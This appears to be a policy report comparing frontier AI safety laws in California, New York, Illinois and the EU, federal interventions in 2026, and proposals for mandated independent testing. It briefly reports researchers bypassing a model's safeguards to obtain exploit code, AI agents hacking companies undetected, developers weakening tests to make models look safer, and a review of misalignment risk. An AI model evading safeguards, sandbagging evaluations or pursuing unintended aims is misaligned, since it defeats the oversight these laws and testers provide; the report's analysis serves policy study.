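Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but Article 55 binds them either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a company that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signing helps because the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof.

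In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers testing. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. His criticism is fair on outside evaluators, because the act doesn't require them. But Meta must still test its models and persuade the AI Office that its tests are good enough. Its report on Muse Spark named eight outside testers, so refusing to sign the Code doesn't seem to have led Meta to test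 less.

Mistral signed the whole Code, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published danger tests for the company's Large 3 model. Mistral may have sent the AI Office results that it never published, or the Code's safety chapter may not apply to that model, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

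The EU AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It could therefore have someone repeat a test that a company claimed its model had passed, a power that SB 53 gives no Californian agency. But as of early December 2026 the office had held its powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them.

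The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, left these duties intact. It postponed other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the duties on models and the AI Office's powers stayed on schedule. The amendments also made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will therefore oversee both a developer's model and any chatbot the developer builds on it.

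### The four laws compared

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no minimum revenue |
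| Is testing required? | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Only what the framework promises | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| Outside testers | Company must disclose their role | Company must disclose their role | Company must disclose their role; a separate auditor checks compliance | Optional under the act; required by the Code, with two exceptions |
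| Timing | Public report by release | Public report by release | Public report by release; audit every year | Under the Code, full assessment before release and report to the AI Office by release, with a possible short extension |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
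| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |

Only the European fine grows with the size of the company. The invented developer that gains $35 million by launching two weeks early and commits three violations could pay at most $3 million in California and, once their laws apply, $7 million each in New York and Illinois. With a one-in-four chance of paying the full $17 million, its expected cost is $4.25 million, far below the gain.

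A developer with $2 billion in turnover and the same one-in-four chance of the maximum European fine would face an expected fine of $15 million. The expected fine would exceed $35 million only if turnover were above about $4.7 billion. The European fine could therefore deter the largest developers by itself, but only if they believe the Commission would impose close to the maximum.

### Does the strictest rule become the floor everywhere?

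Within the United States, the California, New York and Illinois laws largely work as a national floor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models nationwide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues much the same. Few companies would give up customers in all three states to avoid publishing a report, and an audit for Illinois would reveal a broken promise wherever the company's customers live.

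The European rules can also affect other countries. A company that tests a model before its European launch doesn't need to repeat the test for Americans. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have written one framework for several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws on both the European Code and SB 53.

If a developer uses one document for both the European Code and California's SB 53, a promise made for the Code can become a legal duty in California. Suppose a developer promises outside evaluators 20 business days with each model because the Code recommends it. If that promise is in its SB 53 framework, breaking it also violates California law, and the state's attorney general could sue even if the AI Office did nothing. A company can avoid this by keeping separate documents or by writing the shared one in general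 terms, as OpenAI did.

A company can also avoid the European rules for a while by launching elsewhere first. The Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the European market, so a developer could start selling in America on 1 June and finish its European tests in July. Developers have treated Europe separately before. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. A late European launch costs sales, but a company facing close competition at home might accept that.

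The European rules are therefore a working floor for developers that launch everywhere at once, and a much weaker one for those that don't.

### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

European law can fully cover a small company that the American state laws do not cover. For example, none of the three state laws would apply to a developer with 200 staff and €40 million in sales that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, but in Europe it would have to test the model like any other developer. If it signed the Code, it could write a less detailed report and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

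If the same developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, all three states would require it to publish a basic report with each release. But all three fine only large developers for failing to publish one, so a start-up could release a very capable model without testing it for dangers and face no fine under these laws.

Foreign companies have no exemption. New York's act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so it would have to produce a framework and a report under the act if it offered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in New York. The European rules apply wherever the developer is based, as the AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes. They also cover a developer that sells only a finished chatbot, because the European Commission's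 *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a developer places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and sells that product.

These duties are harder to enforce against a company abroad. The Illinois attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or property in the United States. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives officials someone to contact, but a developer with little European business might ignore those officials too.

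Releasing weights for free doesn't remove the duty to test or report. In New York and Illinois, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so posting the weights online counts. In Europe, free open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists no exemption from evaluation and adversarial testing. The Code also requires safeguards suited to how a company releases its model. For open weights, that means testing whether users could remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

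One company's release of a powerful open model could, however, exempt many of its rivals' models at once from the Code's security commitment, which is meant to prevent the theft of weights. Signatories don't have to meet the commitment for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible for each model taken alone, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

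The American laws also leave a gap when one company trains an open model and another sells it. New York counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. An American firm could download a powerful Chinese model, adjust it slightly and sell access in New York without having to report any tests to the state. The Chinese developer might have to report its tests, but New York would have little power to make it comply.

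## Can the federal government override or replace the state floor?

Congress could override the state laws with a federal law, but it had not done so as of 5 December 2026. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the Trump administration has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. It has also set up a federal testing framework that is officially voluntary and has secret terms. Neither step displaces SB 53. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced a developer to withdraw two models, which SB 53 gives no one in California the power to do.

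### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computer systems from AI-assisted hacking. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told them to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can:

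- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a single day's access would comply with the order. The period is counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 August and to everyone on 1 September, the government could get access as early as 2 July.

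The order's framework covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would fall outside it. CAISI also tests some models for biological risks under its own voluntary agreements. SB 53 covers both hacking and biological risks. The order doesn't require developers to change anything in response to the government's findings, and section 3 ends by disclaiming any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

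Three days after the signing, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

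The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. It was still secret in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

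### Anthropic's withdrawn models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

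The directive relied on export controls, which can apply to giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as well as to sending it abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.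 Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but its account is specific enough for the government to check.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos was still limited to selected organizations. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter listed commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them.

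Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable's safeguards, and nobody had accused Anthropic of skipping tests.

### OpenAI's limited launch

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

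OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026. He makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center. The government first showed that it could remove a model from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited launch it didn't want, then waited for what an Axios source called a green light. Conner concedes that no single step amounts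 to licensing, but argues that together they do.

Lutnick's own statement supports Conner's case. When Fable returned, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

The White House rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. OpenAI also called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, presented the action against Anthropic as a temporary response to a safety problem and said the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

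Just Security argues that an order could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. But the courts can protect a company only if it is willing to sue. A lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the 19 days that Fable was unavailable, and it would have antagonized officials whose cooperation the company needed for its next launch.

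Anthropic's case looks more like a product recall, since the government acted after release, based on one report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. OpenAI's case is closer to a licence, since officials approved customers before the public launch. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch. It is harder to say whether the term describes a lasting system, because there have been only two episodes, both in one month, and the framework that followed is not public.

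### Can a company freely refuse?

Conner argues that if the government punishes companies that don't comply, a programme is voluntary in name only. The public record supports only part of this argument, because it shows that the government can remove a model from the market but not that Anthropic had refused a request about Fable. Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards beforehand. The company was also in a long dispute with the Defense Department, which makes the motive for the directive hard to judge. Conner himself says the action may have been legitimate.

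A threat doesn't have to be explicit to affect a decision, though. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days. Suppose OpenAI feared that refusing it might lead to a 19-day suspension like Fable's. If each lost day cost the same, accepting the delay would make sense only if the chance of a suspension was above 13/19, or about 68%. But a suspension probably costs more per day, because customers have already built products on the model. If it cost three times as much, a chance above about 23% would be enough. A company could reasonably accept the delay for this reason and still describe its choice as voluntary.

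Pressure of this kind could strengthen testing. The nuclear operators' peer reviews worked partly because a regulator could close plants. But that regulator had a statute and published rules, so operators knew roughly what would get a plant closed. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can cooperate with federal testers and still lose its model three days after launch, which gives other developers less reason to cooperate.

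### What secrecy costs

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. If it published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, and some of the tasks might help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could disclose who makes a decision, how long it may take, on what grounds officials may object, and how a company can appeal, without revealing the test tasks.

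The secrecy also weakens the framework's support for the testing norm, because each developer's willingness to test depends partly on its confidence that rivals face the same demands. Participating developers may know the rules, but they can't see how officials apply them to competitors. If one company's model gets through in two days and another's takes a month, the slower company can't tell whether its model was more dangerous or its relations with the White House were worse.

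Conner worries about deliberate favouritism. An administration could, for example, make one political party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other's, or hold back a model while approving one from a company in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but because the terms are secret, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had. It is also unclear whether the framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by Britain's AISI.

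Tech Policy Press argues that officials should use a published computing threshold or a classified test of ability only to decide which models to examine. It says they also need tests for dangerous abilities and a way to notice when further training has changed a model.

### How federal law can displace state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this explicitly by passing a statute that forbids states to regulate a subject. Courts will also set aside a state law that makes it impossible to obey a federal law or seriously obstructs the federal law's purpose. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law with their own regulations, but only under powers Congress has given them.

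*The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that an executive order instructs the federal government and doesn't preempt state law by itself. President Trump's order of December 2025 therefore told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 and flag them to a new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. The Attorney General set up the task force in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

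Creating the task force did not change any company's obligations. The law firm Baker Botts says those obligations would change only after Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department challenges it, and a court rules against it. Until a challenge succeeds, companies must keep obeying the state law, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

### From Colorado to California

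On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's SB24-205, a law on algorithms that help decide matters such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. The Justice Department joined the case later that month, objecting that the law forces AI models to produce false results and exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer wrote that this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Colorado's was also the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

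Manatt expected the task force to consider California's SB 53 as well. But most of the Colorado arguments don't fit SB 53, which doesn't dictate a model's answers or regulate discrimination, so the federal government would need other grounds to challenge it.

The most promising challenge to SB 53 is probably on free speech grounds, since the law makes companies publish documents about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is as contested as those definitions. California could answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own product, and that courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose factual information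 about products. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

An argument based on interstate commerce looks weaker. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. An argument that SB 53 conflicts with the June order would be weaker still. The order places no requirements on developers, so they can comply with both, and SB 53 lets them redact their reports to protect national security.

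### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, two days after the President's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

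The draft would also require audits of the leading developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That is twice as often as in Illinois, so the draft could increase outside checking even while it suspended the state laws. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

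A Senate draft would have gone further by creating a duty of care for AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state law includes a power to block a release. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

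Those elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. A bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In the most likely bargain, Democrats would accept some preemption in exchange for stronger federal duties, though the reaction to the House draft suggests that many would want major concessions.

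### SB 53's own provision for federal standards

SB 53 allows federal rules to replace one of its duties, the reporting of critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

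A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 10 days, and California designated that law. A developer that chose this route and reported on day 12 would violate SB 53, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, because failing to meet a designated federal standard breaches the state law. If the federal standard later became too weak, the office would have to revoke the designation.

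The provision doesn't extend to safety frameworks or transparency reports, so taking part in federal testing wouldn't excuse a developer from either. The June framework is also a poor candidate for designation because its known purpose is access before release, and California would have difficulty judging whether a secret document was equivalent to its own rules.

### One national rule or state floors?

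The administration argues that state laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance hardest for start-ups. This is a serious concern for AI law in general but a weak objection to the frontier laws, because the main duties in the three states are similar and the heaviest apply only to large developers.

A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government knows more than the states. It has classified information about weapons and hacking, and CAISI already tests unreleased models. One federal standard could also apply equally to every developer. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Anthropic has an interest in such a process because it just lost a product to an unexplained order, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

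Defenders of state laws point out that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. ARI considers SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, and if Congress copied it and barred states from adding to it, Illinois would lose its audits. A three-year freeze is also long in this industry. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI alone released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

Congress could also set a federal minimum for testing and leave states free to require more. Developers would then still face different requirements in different states, which supporters of preemption most want to avoid.

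### If the state laws fell and nothing replaced them

No American law would then specifically require a frontier developer to write a safety framework, follow it, or report on its tests. The table shows what would be left.

| What would remain | Would it require testing? | What could happen to a developer that skips tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own framework and public pledges | Only as a promise | Criticism |
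| CAISI agreements and the federal framework | No | No stated penalty; officials might apply pressure |
| Export controls | No | The government might restrict a model it considers dangerous |
| Consumer protection law | No | Penalties if the company lies about its testing |
| Ordinary liability law | No | Damages, after someone has been harmed |
| The EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models on the European market | A fine that can grow with the company's turnover |

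Consumer protection law would probably survive a freeze limited to laws about developing AI models, but a broader freeze might weaken it. If SB 53 disappeared, a company that believes the law ended the White House pledge might not consider itself bound by the pledge again.

The leading developers would probably keep testing, as they did before SB 53, and most would still have to meet European Union requirements. Losing the law would matter more for a developer like SpaceXAI, which was late with its card for Grok 4.5. Without the state laws, it would have no American deadline and could lawfully publish nothing.

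## Should the law require the tests themselves?

As of 5 December 2026, no American law required frontier developers to run specific safety tests before release. California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both want the state to set standards and have outsiders check models against them. Such a law would stop a careless company from choosing its own tests, but it couldn't guarantee that a model is safe, because current tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out.

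### What California has enacted and what it is considering

In early September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on third-party checks of AI (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to use these organizations or auditors.

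Newsom followed these laws with an order to state agencies on 18 September. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites attempts to make biological weapons with AI and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out its duties under the auditor law. The order also asked for advice, by 16 November, on four possible changes to the law:

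- placing verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly;
- making developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Kuang noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the kill switch revives part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. In his order, Newsom only asked for advice on the switch, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* confirms that developers don't yet have to build one.

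The advice came out on 18 November as a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It mainly proposes that the state, instead of each company, set baseline standards, according to the official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

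Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, lists more of the recommendations. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, so it could cover the outside red-teamers that SB 53 leaves out.

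Becerra called the report a starting point and said he would move quickly with the legislature from January. Wolffe reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) that McNerney wants to establish safety standards and mandate safety evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker proposed a bill in October on the "pacing" of AI development. Becker's later official notice, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* (4 December), promises transparency, accountability and safeguards against rapidly growing abilities, but doesn't describe any test.

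On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for these laws before they pass. He would prefer a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately. Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call it, since the new legislature doesn't meet until 7 December. Without a special session, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

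| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status on 5 December | What it means for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | SB 813 | Law | The state will certify verification organizations; developers need not use them |
| Early September | AB 1405 | Law | Auditors face standards; developers need not hire one |
| 18 September | Executive Order N-9-26 | In force | Sets deadlines for state agencies only |
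| 20 October | Becker's pacing bill | Proposal | The official notice describes no test |
| 18 November | *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Would require independent testing and state standards |
| November | McNerney's new bill | Proposal | Would mandate safety evaluations |
| 1 December | Newsom's next order | Announced, not issued | Would start administrative work on laws that haven't passed |

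### Who should choose the tests?

In an endorsement included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra argues for going further than SB 53 on the grounds that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety". Under SB 53, companies largely grade their own safety, so the least careful company can set itself the lowest standard.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach in their Carnegie report of November 2026, though they want California to go further. They argue that AI changes so quickly that legislating too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise.

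The risk of entrenching bad rules is a good reason not to write a danger threshold into law before anyone knows where it should be. It is a weaker argument against requiring tests, because a company that runs no tests produces no evidence. Even when companies do test, if five developers each use their own test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, officials can't easily compare the results. They would learn more if one outside team ran the same test on all five models. The state could require this without yet deciding what result would be too dangerous.

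Disclosure has one advantage over a standard test because it lets companies try different methods. If every developer had to use the same virology questions, they might all miss the same danger. A sensible requirement would therefore include some common tests and leave time for testers to explore.

### Can the law keep up with the models?

Anthropic's worry about "prescriptive technical mandates" is realistic, since tests quickly become too easy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both retired tests for this reason. If a 2025 statute had required those tests, developers would still have to run them and would learn almost nothing from them.

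Legal definitions can have the same problem. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

The usual solution is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency set the details. In November 2025, ARI recommended this approach for a federal version of SB 53, with an agency able to change which models and developers the law covers, what a framework must contain, and which incidents companies must report. It warned that Congress could otherwise lock in a standard that the technology would soon outgrow, since amending a federal law can take years even when most people agree. ARI was less worried about California, whose legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a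 year.

Agencies can be slow too. Newsom's order gives California until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, almost eight months after he signed SB 813. He presented that schedule as speeding the law up. OpenAI released three major models in a similar length of time. If the agency had to approve every new hacking test, its list of tests would usually be at least one model behind.

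A rule about effort, like the European Code's, would last longer than a list of tests because it would stay current without new legislation. California could require certified testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and let them choose the questions. But companies would find it harder to know in advance what would satisfy the rule. Testers would also have a lot of power, so it would matter more who they are and who picks them.

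### Would a legal minimum lower the standard elsewhere?

Another objection is that companies already exceeding the legal minimum might cut back to it. Suppose four developers each give outside evaluators three weeks with a new model and a fifth gives them none. The state then requires two weeks, and the first four developers cut their testing to match. Every model now gets tested, but total testing time falls from 12 weeks to 10.

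This could still be an improvement. Testing is likely to find the most obvious dangers in the first two weeks, so the extra testing of the fifth model could easily outweigh the loss of the third week on the other four. But the loss would outweigh the gain if the four careful companies had much more capable models, or if the most serious problems took three weeks to find.

One way to encourage testing beyond a legal minimum is to set two standards. The California Assembly analysed a version of SB 813 that included minimum standards for meeting the state's legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them. A company could then gain some public credit for doing more testing than the law requires. That might matter to developers that market themselves as careful, but it would have little effect on others.

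Developers haven't cut back to the minimum under SB 53. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for example, went far beyond the summary the law requires. But this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a stricter law, because SB 53's minimum is so low that almost any serious testing exceeds it.

The current law, SB 53, punishes a developer for breaking its own promises, so a developer can reduce its risk by promising less. The vaguer framework that OpenAI adopted for SB 53 in May 2026 may be an example. If the law required the test itself, a developer that deleted its promise to test would still have to do it.

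If the law made developers hold back models that tested as dangerous, they would again have a reason not to look very hard for danger. A developer could use weak prompts, give the model poor tools, or stop the test early, and any of these would lower the model's danger score and make it look safer than it is. A law that requires a particular result therefore needs testers who don't work for the developer.

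### Who would do the testing?

According to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of other governments want mandatory audits, but their legislators are still learning about the pitfalls. One is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them.

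The November report suggests licensing verification organizations and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also says the state should consider assigning evaluations to them instead of letting companies hire their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who otherwise praised the report, pointed out that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the testers.

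Who chooses the tester probably matters more than who pays. If the state assigns the tester, the developer can pay for the test but can't punish a critical report by hiring someone else next time. But the tester would then depend on officials for work, and might avoid embarrassing a governor who wants good relations with the industry. The state could reduce that risk by choosing at random from a list of licensed testers. It would also have to guarantee their access, because a company may not cooperate with a tester it didn't choose.

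There may also be too few testers, a problem the European Code already allows for. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many a Californian requirement would need. If five developers each release four major models a year, and a team needs 20 business days to test one model for one kind of danger, testing all the models for that danger takes 400 team-days. If a team has 220 working days a year, covering four kinds of danger would take about seven teams, testing on every working day.

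More than seven teams could be needed at once, because launches come in clusters. If three companies finished models in the same week, testing for each of the four kinds of danger would take three teams, or 12 in total. These teams would need virologists or expert hackers, whom the developers also want to hire. A shortage of testers is a better argument for phasing the requirement in, starting with the most capable models, than for having no requirement.

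Testers will also have other work. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, wants verification organizations to give first priority to monitoring steps towards self-improving AI. AVERI has an obvious interest in the growth of auditing, but this priority is reasonable given what the leading models can now do. Following it would leave fewer people to test for biological weapons or hacking risks.

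AVERI also supports the report's proposal to count a company as large if it invests heavily in AI research, regardless of its revenue. This would close the gap in SB 53 for start-ups that have raised billions but sold little.

### What a test result can prove

METR's recent work on Anthropic suggests that a good tester can tell only to some extent whether a model is safe, although this ability has been taken for granted in the dispute so far. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. METR assessed the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

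METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

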